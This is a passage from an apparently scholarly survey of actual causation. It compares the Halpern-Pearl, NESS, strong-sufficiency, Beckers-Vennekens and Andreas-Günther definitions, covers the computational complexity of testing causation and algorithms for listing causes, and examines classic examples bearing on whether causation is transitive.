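Philosophers' examples have a handful of variables, but a model of a computer system may have hundreds, which is too many to check every contingency by hand. Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the model. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for it. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only as a polynomial in their size.

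On the modified definition, AC2 is in NP because a witness is a short proof that it holds. To check the witness, a computer holds W at its actual values, changes the cause and solves the equations once. AC3 is in co-NP because a smaller set that works is a short proof that the candidate is not minimal. Halpern shows that checking both conditions is complete for the class D₁ᴾ, which combines one NP question with one co-NP question. When the candidate cause is a single event, AC3 holds automatically, and the problem is NP-complete.

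The older definitions are harder to check because, once a suitable contingency is found, AC2(b) must still hold for every way of restoring actual values. Questions of the form "is there a contingency such that, for every restoration, the effect occurs?" belong to a higher class, Σ₂ᴾ. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed that deciding causation under the original definition is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general and NP-complete when every variable is binary. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem is D₂ᴾ-complete under the updated definition. This class also covers the minimality check, which is harder under the updated definition because causes can have several conjuncts.

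Allowing only actual values to be held fixed leaves far fewer contingencies to check. Suppose we test whether one event is a cause in a model with 20 two-valued variables besides the event and the effect. On the original definition, each of these variables can follow its equation, be set to 0 or be set to 1, which gives roughly 3.5 billion contingencies (3²⁰). On the modified definition, each can only follow its equation or be held at its actual value, which gives about a million (2²⁰).

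The modified definition is not the easiest for every kind of model, however. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies models that engineers use to trace system failures. These models are built entirely from "and" and "or". One example is the fish doorbell in Utrecht, where a lock fails to open for migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. In such models, the problem is NP-complete under the original and modified definitions but solvable in polynomial time under the updated one.

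Computing a degree of responsibility takes more work than answering a single yes-or-no question, because it requires finding the smallest number of changes. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows that in models with two-valued variables, the degree can be computed with a number of NP questions that grows only logarithmically with the model's size. One can, for instance, repeatedly halve the range in which the smallest number must lie.

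### What the algorithms can do

Listing all the causes of an effect is harder than testing one candidate. Each variable may then belong to the candidate cause, be held fixed or follow its equation, so even the modified definition again allows three options per variable.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, an algorithm that lists every cause under the modified definition by working backwards. TrAC starts by supposing that the effect did not occur and works out which combinations of values could have led to that. To test a candidate cause, it looks for a combination that matches the actual context and the actual values of the variables held fixed. This takes a single lookup instead of a search through alternative values of the cause. The shortcut does not work in general for the original definition, because that definition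 has an extra condition about restoring values.

TrAC handled all 390 random test models, which had between 3 and 15 two-valued variables, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. It ran out of memory with 16 variables. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so a bigger machine would not help much.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents search methods that can handle larger models but may miss some causes. The basic method is a beam search, which keeps only the most promising changes at each step. A second method, ISI, looks first among the direct causes of the effect, then among the direct causes of those, and so on. ISI found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds in a 113-variable model of ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. This model suits ISI because each cause involves only one or two attackers.

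Reyd and colleagues also tested both methods on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, counting a model as solved only if the method found exactly the right set of causes:

| Method | Models solved |
|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping 4 options at each step | 59% |
| Beam search, keeping 256 options | 83% |
| Exact ISI, with the correct graph | 100% |
| Exact ISI, with up to one arrow missing per variable | 40% |
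| Exact ISI, with up to two arrows missing per variable | 14% |

Extra arrows only slowed the search, so when using ISI it is safer to include an arrow if you are unsure whether one variable influences another. Woydt and colleagues present TrAC as the first method proved to list all the causes and nothing else, but Reyd and colleagues also prove this for exact ISI.

Another approach, which Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) take in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, is to randomly sample witnesses, the sets of variables to hold fixed, and average the results into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. An estimate from a limited number of samples can miss a cause whose witnesses are rare, and in the worst case finding such a witness takes as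 long as checking every candidate set.

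## Must a cause also be sufficient for its effect?

All the definitions so far require some situation in which the effect would not have occurred. An older approach, from philosophy and law, starts with the conditions that were enough to make it occur. A short circuit, for example, can burn down a house only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler to put the fire out. Together these three conditions are enough for a fire, but the other two are not enough without the short circuit.

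The philosopher J. L. Mackie used this example in 1965 and called the short circuit an INUS condition of the fire, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The whole set is unnecessary because the house could have burned down in another way. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test for tort law, called the NESS test. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which must actually have held. Both ideas build on the work of Hart and Honoré.

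This approach handles symmetric overdetermination easily. One arsonist's match and the dryness of the forest are together sufficient for a fire, but the dryness alone is not, so the match is a cause. The other arsonist's match doesn't change this, because it belongs to a different sufficient set, and a cause has to be necessary only for the sufficiency of its own set. Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity that the but-for test requires.

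Preemption is harder to handle. Suppose a set of conditions is sufficient for an effect if the set and the laws of nature together guarantee the effect. Billy's accurate throw then seems sufficient for the bottle to end up broken, since either his rock breaks it or something else already has. That would make his throw an INUS condition even when something else broke the bottle first. Barometers raise a similar problem. If a barometer works, a falling reading guarantees falling pressure and therefore a storm, but the reading doesn't cause the storm. Lewis gave cases like these as reasons to turn to counterfactuals.

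Wright responds by requiring causal sufficiency. In a passage quoted in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), Wright explains that the set must contain every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the effect. Causal laws run only from cause to effect, and each covers one immediate step, so no such law leads from a barometer reading to the weather. The requirement also excludes Billy's throw as a cause if the law about rocks and bottles requires a rock to hit an intact bottle.

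Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test still lacks a definition of "sufficient". In one of the paper's examples, it matters whether a poisoned woman was still alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial but doesn't see how it helps the test on the most obvious readings of "sufficient". He thinks a proper definition needs causal models. Wright distrusted such models because of their link to counterfactuals. Beckers thinks the distrust is unnecessary, because a structural equation can be read as a set of causal laws. For example, "E = A or B" contains the laws "if A, then E" and "if B, then E".

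### Three kinds of sufficiency

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers distinguishes three ways in which X = x can be sufficient for Y = y in a model:

- Weak sufficiency: if we set X to x and leave the other equations alone, Y is y in every context.
- Direct sufficiency: if we set X to x, Y is y whatever values we give to all the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency: X = x is directly sufficient for the values of a whole network of variables that includes Y = y.

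In a row of three dominoes, the fall of the first is not directly sufficient for the fall of the third, because someone could hold up the second. But it is directly sufficient for the fall of the second, which is directly sufficient for the fall of the third. The fall of the first is therefore strongly sufficient for the fall of the third, along a network that contains the second and third dominoes.

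Each kind also has a version that considers only the actual context, which makes six versions. To test whether the cause was necessary for the set's sufficiency, we can either give the cause a different value or remove it from the set and leave its value open. Combining these two tests with the six versions gives twelve definitions. Beckers proves that one of them is impossible to satisfy and that several others are equivalent.

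One of the twelve is the modified HP definition, which uses weak sufficiency in the actual context and gives the cause a different value. Because this kind of sufficiency adds no restriction, the modified definition could do without clause AC2(b). Beckers argues that the two older HP definitions don't express the NESS idea, because their AC2(b) allows a supposedly sufficient set to contain values that never occurred.

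If we require weak sufficiency in every context instead, Mackie's problem with preemption returns. The bottle shatters in every context if Billy throws. If he doesn't, it survives in contexts where Suzy doesn't throw either. So Billy's throw counts as a cause.

### Sufficiency by way of what actually happened

Beckers recommends strong sufficiency, tested by giving the cause a different value. On this definition, X = x causes Y = y if:

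1. Both actually occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and a network N that includes Y, such that if X and W have their actual values, every variable in N has its actual value too, whatever values we give to the remaining variables.
3. For some other value x′, X = x′ and the actual values of W are not strongly sufficient for Y = y along N or any smaller network within it.
4. No smaller set of the events in X = x satisfies these conditions.

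For Suzy's throw, W can be empty and N can contain SH and BS. If she throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whatever we do to Billy's throw or his rock. If she doesn't throw and we stop Billy's rock from hitting, the bottle survives. So her throw is a cause.

Billy's throw can shatter the bottle only if his rock hits it (BH = 1). But the network must have its actual values, and BH was actually 0. So any set of actual values that is sufficient for the shattering must depend on Suzy's rock, and that set would still be sufficient if Billy didn't throw.

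One lit match is directly sufficient for the forest fire, but one unlit match is not, because the other match might be unlit too. Each lit match is therefore a cause by itself, as it is under the updated HP definition. Under the modified HP definition, each is only part of a cause.

The strong-sufficiency definition holds the cause, W and the network at their actual values and considers every possible value of the other variables. The updated HP definition instead uses one contingency, then restores actual values to test whether the effect still occurs.

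Changing the value of the cause also works better than removing it. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way. The flip is strongly sufficient for the arrival. If we remove it, nothing guarantees the arrival, so the flip would count as a cause. If we change its value instead, the train takes the left-hand track and is just as certain to arrive, so the flip does not count as a cause.

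This result assumes that a single variable records which track the train takes. If each track has its own variable, the network for the flip contains the right-hand track but not the left. Leaving the switch unflipped is then not sufficient along that network, so the flip counts as a cause.

### Comparing strong sufficiency with the HP definitions

Beckers reports that the strong-sufficiency definition differs from the updated definition on only one of Halpern and Pearl's own examples, in which a major and a sergeant both order a charge. The updated definition counts the sergeant's order as a cause, but the strong-sufficiency definition does not, because the sergeant's order guarantees a charge only together with the major's, which is enough on its own. The modified definition doesn't count the sergeant's order as a cause either.

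The gang member who copies the leader fires a shot that is directly sufficient for the death, so the shot is a cause on the strong-sufficiency definition, although it is not even part of a cause on the modified definition.

Beckers claims another advantage in the vote at the ranch, reporting that only the first two votes for the round-up are causes of the round-up. This seems to be a mistake. Consider the first person's vote for the round-up together with the three votes for the campfire:

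- If the second person votes for the round-up, the first two agree, and their choice wins.
- If the second person votes for the campfire, the last four agree, and the first person's choice wins.

The group goes on the round-up either way, so these four votes are directly sufficient for it. They would not be sufficient if the third person had also voted for the round-up, because the campfire could then win by a majority. The third person's vote against the round-up is therefore a cause of the group going on it, and so are the fourth and fifth people's votes. The modified definition has the same problem if parts of causes count as causes.

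Beckers's comparison of six versions of the loaded-gun example is more persuasive. A loads B's gun, C shoots the prisoner with another gun, and the equation for the death is still D = (A and B) or C. The versions differ in whether B shoots and in how B's and C's shots are related. The table gives the status of A's loading the gun as a cause of the death:

| Does B shoot? | Relation between the shots | Strong sufficiency | Updated HP | Modified HP |
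|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | independent | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| yes | B copies C | cause | not a cause | no part |
| yes | C copies B | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| no | independent | not a cause | not a cause | no part |
| no | B shoots only if C doesn't | not a cause | cause | no part |
| no | C shoots only if B doesn't | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |

Under the strong-sufficiency definition, loading the gun is a cause if and only if B fires it. Under the two HP definitions, changing only the relation between the shots changes whether loading the gun is a cause. In the fifth row, the updated HP definition counts loading a backup's gun as a cause of the death, although the backup never fired.

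The strong-sufficiency definition also has an odd consequence. In one of Beckers's models, an effect can occur by any of three routes, like a parcel that a driver can deliver by three roads. The driver takes the motorway if it is open and otherwise takes one of two smaller roads, depending on the weather. The parcel arrives whichever road the driver takes, as long as the driver sets out. Yet the definition counts the open motorway as a cause of the arrival, because if the motorway were closed, the driver's setting out would not be enough to determine the route.

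The open motorway is not a cause under any of the HP definitions, because they all require the effect to depend on the cause under some supposition, and there is no such supposition here. Beckers finds both answers plausible, but the open motorway seems hard to distinguish from the engineer's switch.

### Production and dependence

Hall distinguishes two relations, production and dependence. Perhaps a single definition is so hard to find because we call both of them causation.

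Production, unlike dependence, requires a connected process from cause to effect. Hall describes a case of dependence without production, in which Suzy flies a bomber and Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no connected process links the two.

Hall's account of production starts from sufficiency. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the later event would still have occurred had those been the only events at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no proper subset of it is sufficient. Hall's test for sufficiency removes all other events at that time, whereas strong sufficiency varies the remaining variables.

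Beckers and Joost Vennekens combine a chain of production with a counterfactual condition. They developed their definition without having the NESS test in mind, but Beckers later showed that it contains a version of the test:

- C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if c and some other actual values together guarantee e, whatever the remaining variables are, and those other values alone do not.
- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from c to e.
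- C = c causes E = e, on the Beckers–Vennekens definition, if c is a NESS cause of e and some alternative value c′ would not have been a NESS cause of e.

These chains are broader than production in Hall's sense, because they can include things that did not happen. For example, Billy's shot is a NESS cause of the bombing through the enemy's failure to attack.

Beckers reports that e depends on c in the but-for sense exactly when c is a NESS cause of e and some alternative to c would have been a NESS cause of a different outcome. The Beckers–Vennekens definition has the same structure but a weaker second condition, which requires only that the alternative would not have helped to bring about e.

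The definition requires that a cause's absence would not also have caused the effect, which is too strict in cases of preemption. Trainee's shot is a direct NESS cause of Victim's death. But not firing would have led Supervisor to fire and kill Victim, so it would also have been a NESS cause of the death. The definition therefore doesn't count Trainee's shot as a cause. It also excludes Suzy's throw, because not throwing would have let Billy's rock hit. Beckers and Vennekens added considerations of probability and timing to deal with such cases.

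Beckers's own repair, the Counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition, requires a cause to be a NESS cause of the effect along some path. It also requires that an alternative value not be a NESS cause of the same effect along that path or any part of it. Trainee's shot is a cause because it leads directly to the death, whereas not firing would have led to it through Supervisor. Suzy's throw is a cause because it leads to the effect through her own hit, whereas not throwing would have led to it through Billy's.

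Under both definitions, the chain keeps its actual values, and we trace the alternative value through the equations without holding anything fixed. Each arsonist's match is therefore a cause by itself, because leaving it unlit would not have helped to start the fire.

### Removing information about what happened

Most of these tests suppose that the cause was absent. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, start by removing information about what happened, and then ask whether adding the cause brings the effect back. Their analysis applies to variables with two values. For single events, c causes e if:

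1. Both c and e occurred.
2. We can keep all the equations but discard enough of the actual values that the model leaves open whether e occurred.
3. If we then put c back by an intervention, e follows. It must still follow if we also put back any of the other actual values by intervention.
4. There is no way of discarding actual values, including c, that leaves e open but makes it follow from the absence of c.

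In the two-marksmen example, D = A or B, and all three variables are actually 1. Keeping B = 1 would already imply the death, so we have to discard B = 1. With no values kept, the prisoner might be alive or dead. If we put A = 1 back, the death follows, and restoring the other actual values doesn't change that. If we set A = 0 instead, the death remains undetermined. So the first marksman's shot is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second's.

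Andreas and Günther also count the two shots together as a cause, whereas the updated HP definition counts only the single shots and the modified definition only the pair. In their later chapter, they argue against counting only the two throws together as a cause when two rocks hit a window at once. They think Suzy and Billy could then each truthfully tell a court that they hadn't caused the damage.

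The test leaves the second marksman's shot open instead of setting it to 0, as the updated HP definition does. But the death must also be open, and it is open only because the second marksman might not have fired. The test therefore still depends on that possibility, which the updated definition supposes outright.

Restoring actual values excludes Billy's throw as a cause. If we discard all the actual values and restore only his throw, the bottle must shatter, because one rock or the other will hit it. But if we also restore the fact that his rock missed (BH = 0), the shattering no longer follows from his throw, though it would still follow from Suzy's.

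The analysis also excludes the engineer's flip as a cause. With one variable for each track, the equations guarantee that the train arrives, so its arrival stays settled however much we discard. Andreas and Günther regard this result as correct because they hold that something that could not have failed to happen has no cause. But the analysis then also implies that the train's being on the right-hand track did not cause its arrival, even though the arrival depends on it.

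The same thing happens with the equations for Backup used so far, S = not T and V = T or S. Victim dies whatever Trainee does, so the equations alone guarantee the death and nothing in the model can have caused it. Andreas and Günther avoid this result by including another variable in their model of early preemption. In this story, that variable would be Supervisor's readiness to shoot. Without that readiness, Victim might have lived, so the model can leave open whether Victim dies, and Trainee's shot counts as a cause.

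| Candidate cause | Strong sufficiency | Beckers–Vennekens | CNESS | Andreas and Günther (2022) | Updated HP | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | not a cause | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Trainee's shot, without a variable for Supervisor's readiness | cause | not a cause | cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| The engineer's flip, with a variable for each track | cause | not a cause | cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
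| One arsonist's match | cause | cause | cause | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| The copying gang member's shot | cause | cause | cause | cause | cause | no part |

### Are these really different approaches?

Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers. Beckers's *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) criticises one from 2021, which can count c as a cause of e even when no causal path leads from c to e. Beckers attributes this to their non-standard definition of a causal model and concludes that the proposal is "damaged beyond repair."

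Their 2025 definition, which they call factual difference-making, again removes information but restricts what we may remove. We must keep as many actual values as we can while leaving both c and e open. We may drop equations, except those for variables downstream of c. E must then follow when we hold the kept values fixed and add c. Any discarded value of a variable that is neither upstream nor downstream of c must be deviant, meaning that it departs from a default.

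Each marksman's shot still passes the test. To test one shot, we discard the other. We may do this because Andreas and Günther normally treat an event as more deviant than its absence.

They present this as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, shows that it is equivalent to a partly counterfactual theory, and offers a fully counterfactual one that gives the same results in the cases they discuss. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, goes further and proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther published in 2024 as a regularity theory, the kind of theory that Mackie and Wright held. Beckers also proves that it is equivalent to a counterfactual version, which supposes that c was absent and requires that e does not follow.

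The main step in the proof of the counterfactual version shows that requiring the kept information to leave e open is equivalent to requiring that e does not follow from that information when we add the absence of c. The definition already requires that e follows when we add c. If e also followed when we added the absence of c, it would follow from the kept information alone, so e would not be open.

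One could object that two definitions can agree about every case and still explain causation differently. Beckers accepts this general point but replies that Andreas and Günther argue for their approach mainly from its verdicts, which the counterfactual version shares. The reply seems right, though the counterfactual version is much weaker than the but-for test. It requires only that the absence of c leave open whether e occurs, whereas the but-for test requires that e would not have occurred without c.

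Beckers also objects to the condition about deviant values. Suppose that Victim survives the shooting and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon removes the bullet. A supervisor is ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The equations match those for the version of Backup that includes a variable for the supervisor's readiness, and the trainee surgeon seems to have saved Victim's life just as surely as the trainee assassin threatened it. To leave Victim's survival open, we have to discard the supervisor's readiness. But a supervising surgeon ought to be ready, so that readiness is not deviant and we may not discard it. The 2025 definition therefore implies that the operation did not cause Victim to survive.

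## Does causation carry over along a chain of causes?

Lewis's first theory and the NESS definition both define causation in terms of chains. This makes causation transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Being taller than someone is also transitive, but touching is not, because you can touch a table that touches the wall without touching the wall.

The dispute over whether causation is transitive is about whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect, or only sometimes. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, separates the "only sometimes" view from a stronger denial of transitivity, on which a cause of a cause is never a cause of the final effect. Nobody seems to believe the stronger view. If striking the white ball causes it to hit the red, and the hit causes the red to roll into the pocket, then the strike also causes the red to roll into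 the pocket.

Lewis needed causation always to be transitive so that he could handle preemption. In Backup, his account counts Trainee's shot as a cause of the death only because causation carries over along the chain between them. He also wanted a broad notion of cause, on which the causes of a car crash include the causes of the icy road and the bald tyre.

Broadbent doubts that the argument from preemption to transitivity works. Suppose Able throws a rock at a bottle, and Baker would have thrown if Able hadn't. Lewis needs the bottle to have survived if Able's rock had not hit it. But Able might have thrown and missed, and then Baker might have thrown after all. This objection doesn't rely on backtracking, since it leaves Able's throw in place. Hitchcock argues that we don't need transitivity here, because holding Supervisor's behaviour fixed gives the right verdict about Trainee without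 any chain. We can then take the apparent counterexamples to transitivity at face value.

### A bite before the explosion

In an example from Michael McDermott, a right-handed terrorist has to press a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon, a dog bites his right hand. He presses the button with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion.

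In Hitchcock's model, D is 1 if the dog bites. P is 0 if the terrorist doesn't press the button, 1 if he presses it with his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. E is 1 if the bomb explodes:

- D = 1
- P = 1 + D
- E = 1 if P is 1 or 2, and 0 if P is 0

So P = 2 and E = 1. Each link passes the but-for test. Without the bite, P would have been 1, and if P had been 0, the bomb would not have exploded. But the explosion does not depend on the bite, because E is still 1 when D is set to 0. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition. P varies with D, and E varies with P, but only P = 0 prevents the explosion, and 1 + D is never 0.

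The only route from the bite (D) to the explosion (E) runs through P, so there are no variables off the route to hold fixed, and the route is inactive. The updated HP definition lets us set P to any value, but then the bite no longer affects anything that affects the explosion. On the modified definition, the bite is not part of a cause, because P = 2 is a cause by itself.

The verdict changes if we give each hand its own variable, with L = D for the left hand, R = not D for the right, and E = L or R. If we hold R at its actual value of 0 and remove the bite, the terrorist presses with neither hand, so the bite counts as a cause on all three definitions. Hitchcock rejects this model because it implies that if the dog had not bitten the terrorist and he had not pressed with his right hand, he would not have pressed with his left hand either. That counterfactual is false, or at best indeterminate,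 because he wanted the bomb to go off and so had reason to use his left hand.

### The boulder and the hiker

A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, who sees it coming and ducks. It passes just over his head. The fall caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it seems absurd that the fall caused him to survive. F stands for the fall, D now stands for ducking and S for survival:

- F = 1
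- D = F
- S = (not F) or D

There are two routes from F to S. To test the direct one, we hold D at 1, and the hiker survives with or without the boulder. The route through D leaves no other variable to hold fixed. Setting F to 0 gives D = 0, and he survives because there is no boulder, so neither route is active. The HP definitions give the same result, and no choice of contingency could change it. The hiker dies only if the boulder falls and he fails to duck, so when F is 0, S is 1 whatever value we give D.

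Halpern and Pearl use a hospital story with the same structure. Monday's doctor treats a patient, so Tuesday's doctor does not, and a second dose would be fatal. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to hold back, which causes the patient to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment does not cause the patient to be alive, since without it Tuesday's doctor would give the only dose and the patient would still live. Yet Monday's treatment does cause the patient to be well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, and nobody can be well without being alive. So on their definition, a cause of an event need not be a cause of what the event logically implies.

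The pattern is common outside philosophy. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives the example of body temperature. Hot weather briefly warms the body, which sets off responses that cool it. But we wouldn't say the hot weather caused the body's temperature to be normal afterwards.

Boulder resembles Backup in that the candidate cause affects the outcome along two routes that cancel. In Backup, we could isolate one route by holding Supervisor's behaviour fixed. In Boulder, the danger travels along a direct arrow from F to S, with no variable on it to hold. Hitchcock therefore tries adding one. Let B be 1 if the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head, by which time it is too late to duck, and let D record only whether he ducks in time:

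- F = 1
- D = F
- B = F
- S = (not B) or D

If we hold B at its actual value, 1, and set F to 0, the hiker sees nothing fall, so he doesn't duck, and the boulder hits him. The route through D is therefore active, so the fall is a cause of his survival. It is also a cause on the updated and modified HP definitions, again with B held fixed.

Hitchcock has two responses. The first is to accept that the fall saved the hiker and explain that we miss this because the variable B is hard to think of, and because we have to imagine a boulder appearing in front of someone's face without having fallen. The second, which he prefers, is that the model with B is inappropriate because that possibility is too remote to take seriously. If a hidden machine might really have launched a boulder at the hiker, the possibility would not be remote, and Hitchcock thinks we should then agree that the first boulder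 saved the hiker by making him duck in time.

The second response fits our judgements better, but the definition no longer decides the case. The equations with B are correct and the test has a clear result, yet Hitchcock overrules it by appealing to what we are willing to imagine. Andreas and Günther's objection about Billy's rock failing to arrive also concerned this kind of appeal.

### Three models of a railway switch

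In the engineer's switch example, much can depend on the choice of variables. Let F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch, which sends the train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and let A be 1 if the train arrives. Halpern compares three models.

If a single variable T represents the track, then T = F and the train arrives whether T is 0 or 1, so the flip is not a cause under any of the definitions. This model doesn't test transitivity, because the arrival doesn't depend on T and the chain therefore has no second link. Adding a third value of T, for a train on neither track, gives a proper chain with the same structure as Dog Bite.

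If we give each track its own variable, the equations are R = F, L = not F, and A = L or R. Holding L at its actual value of 0 and setting F to 0 puts the train on neither track, so A = 0. The flip is therefore a cause under all three HP definitions and Hitchcock's. Backup has the same equations once we add a variable for the bullet, with R in place of the bullet and L in place of Supervisor's shot. So if a definition uses only equations and actual values, and it counts Trainee's shot as a cause in that model, it must also count the flip as a cause.

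Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, quote Halpern and Pearl's defence of this verdict. A modeller who gives each track its own equation is treating a broken track as a real possibility, and then it is not so odd to call the switch's position a cause of the arrival.

The third model makes that possibility explicit. LB and RB are 1 if the left-hand and right-hand tracks are blocked, and the train arrives if the track it takes is clear. In fact, both tracks are clear:

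- Updated HP: Set LB to 1. The train arrives if the engineer flips the switch and not otherwise. Changing LB alone doesn't stop the train, so the flip is a cause.
- Modified HP: LB and RB may only stay at 0, and then the train arrives either way. But changing F and LB together stops it, and changing either alone does not. The flip is therefore part of a cause.

The updated definition's verdict comes from supposing a blockage that did not occur. It does not depend on a chain of causes, because this model has no variable between the flip and the arrival.

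If both tracks are blocked, the updated definition counts the flip as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train's arrival would depend on the flip if the left-hand track were clear. Halpern regards both verdicts as mistakes that the modified definition avoids. But it avoids them only if we don't treat parts of causes as causes, since the flip is part of a cause in both situations.

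| Model | Does each link hold by dependence? | Active route | Updated HP | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Bite, one variable for the button | yes | not a cause | not a cause | no part |
| Dog Bite, a variable for each hand | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| Boulder | yes | not a cause | not a cause | no part |
| Boulder, with the point one metre away | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| Switch, one variable for the track | no | not a cause | not a cause | no part |
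| Switch, a variable for each track | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| Switch, variables for blocked tracks | no intermediate variable | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |

### Can transitivity survive the examples?

Lewis accepted that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we resist this conclusion because we confuse what falling boulders generally do with what this one did. Falling boulders generally kill hikers, but this one made the hiker duck and so survive.

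This diagnosis does not fit every case. Douglas Ehring describes someone who throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple. The flame then ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts don't seem to have caused the ignition. Potassium salts don't generally prevent fires from spreading, and flipping a switch doesn't generally stop trains from arriving, so neither example has a general tendency that we could confuse with the particular case.

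Hitchcock adds that, on Lewis's account, our judgement must be strangely uneven. In Backup, we supposedly rely on the obscure step of the vanishing bullet. If chains guided our judgement, Boulder should be easier, because the story itself includes the intermediate event and we can easily imagine the hiker not ducking.

Lewis's broad notion of cause explains why nobody lists a driver's birth among the causes of a crash. The birth may be a cause, but one too remote to be worth mentioning. The boulder, however, is neither remote nor easy to overlook, and Broadbent thinks the broad notion makes such cases harder to explain.

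L. A. Paul defends transitivity differently, by taking causes and effects to be aspects of events. The salts caused the flame's purple color, but the flame's contact with something flammable caused the ignition. Since these are different aspects of the flame, no causal chain connects the salts to the ignition. Likewise, in Dog Bite, the bite affected which hand pressed the button, but the explosion required only that the button be pressed. Cei Maslen reaches a similar result using contrasts. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the presence of a flame rather than none caused the ignition.

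Both proposals describe Dog Bite well. The first link compares P = 2 with P = 1, and the second compares P = 2 with P = 0. Hitchcock thinks Paul's version tidies up causal language in a way we don't need unless we already want to save transitivity.

Neither proposal helps with Boulder. The boulder's fall caused the hiker to duck rather than not duck, and his ducking rather than not ducking caused him to survive, so the contrasts match. The aspects match too, because the same aspect of his ducking, that he got out of the way, both depended on the fall and saved his life. Transitivity therefore fails here even when it is restricted to matching contrasts.

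Hall has suggested that causation cannot be transitive if absences, such as the second doctor's not giving a dose, can be causes and effects. On this view production is transitive and dependence is not. Halpern and Pearl reply that on their definition transitivity fails whether or not absences can be causes. Dog Bite supports them, because the bite, the press and the explosion are all events, not absences.

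### When a chain is safe

When a stroke makes the white ball hit the red and the hit sends the red into the pocket, it is no coincidence that the stroke sent the red into the pocket. Transitivity explains this, and anyone who gives it up needs another explanation. Broadbent considers this the strongest argument for transitivity and thought in 2010 that rival accounts had not answered it.

Halpern answers by looking for conditions that make the inference safe. The results cover only but-for causes. Suppose that X1 is a but-for cause of X2, which is a but-for cause of X3. One set of conditions uses default values, written as 0, which we can think of as the result of doing nothing:

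1. X3 does not actually have its default value.
2. If X1 had been 0, X2 would have been 0.
3. If X1 and X2 had both been 0, X3 would have been 0.

X1 is then a but-for cause of X3. The billiard balls fit this description, since without the stroke neither ball would have moved. Dog Bite does not, because without the bite P would have been 1, not 0. Nor does the hospital story, because without Monday's treatment the patient would have been treated on Tuesday.

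Many chains have no obvious defaults. For example, a student's A+ gets her into Cornell University, so she moves to Ithaca, while an A would have taken her to another university in another city. Halpern shows that any values can serve as the zeros, and that this looser condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But it is not much of a test, because it requires that some change to X1 would have changed X3 through the resulting value of X2, which is very close to what we wanted to find out.

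Halpern's other set of conditions is more useful because it concerns the links and the graph:

- (a) For every value of X2, some value of X1 would produce it.
- (b) X2 lies on every route from X1 to X3.

Since X3 depends on X2, some other value of X2 would change X3. By (a), we can change X1 to produce that value. By (b), changing X1 can affect X3 only through X2, so X3 changes just as it would if we set X2 directly.

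Dog Bite fails (a) because nothing the dog does in the model makes P equal 0. If X2 has only two values, (a) always holds, so a mismatch like the one in Dog Bite can't arise. Boulder fails (b) because an arrow runs directly from the fall to the survival. The switch example with a variable for each track also fails (b), because there is a second route. The conditions are sufficient for causation to carry over, but they aren't necessary, because the effects along several routes don't always cancel out.

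Halpern suggests that people believe causation is transitive because it is transitive in most everyday cases. His evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, who found it hard to think of counterexamples, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

### If the absence would have done the same

Beckers and Vennekens look for a condition that also covers causes without dependence. They start from a conflict between three principles:

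- Dependence: if e depends on c, then c is a cause of e.
- Transitivity: a cause of a cause of e is a cause of e.
- Asymmetry: if c is a cause of e, then the absence of c would not have been a cause of e.

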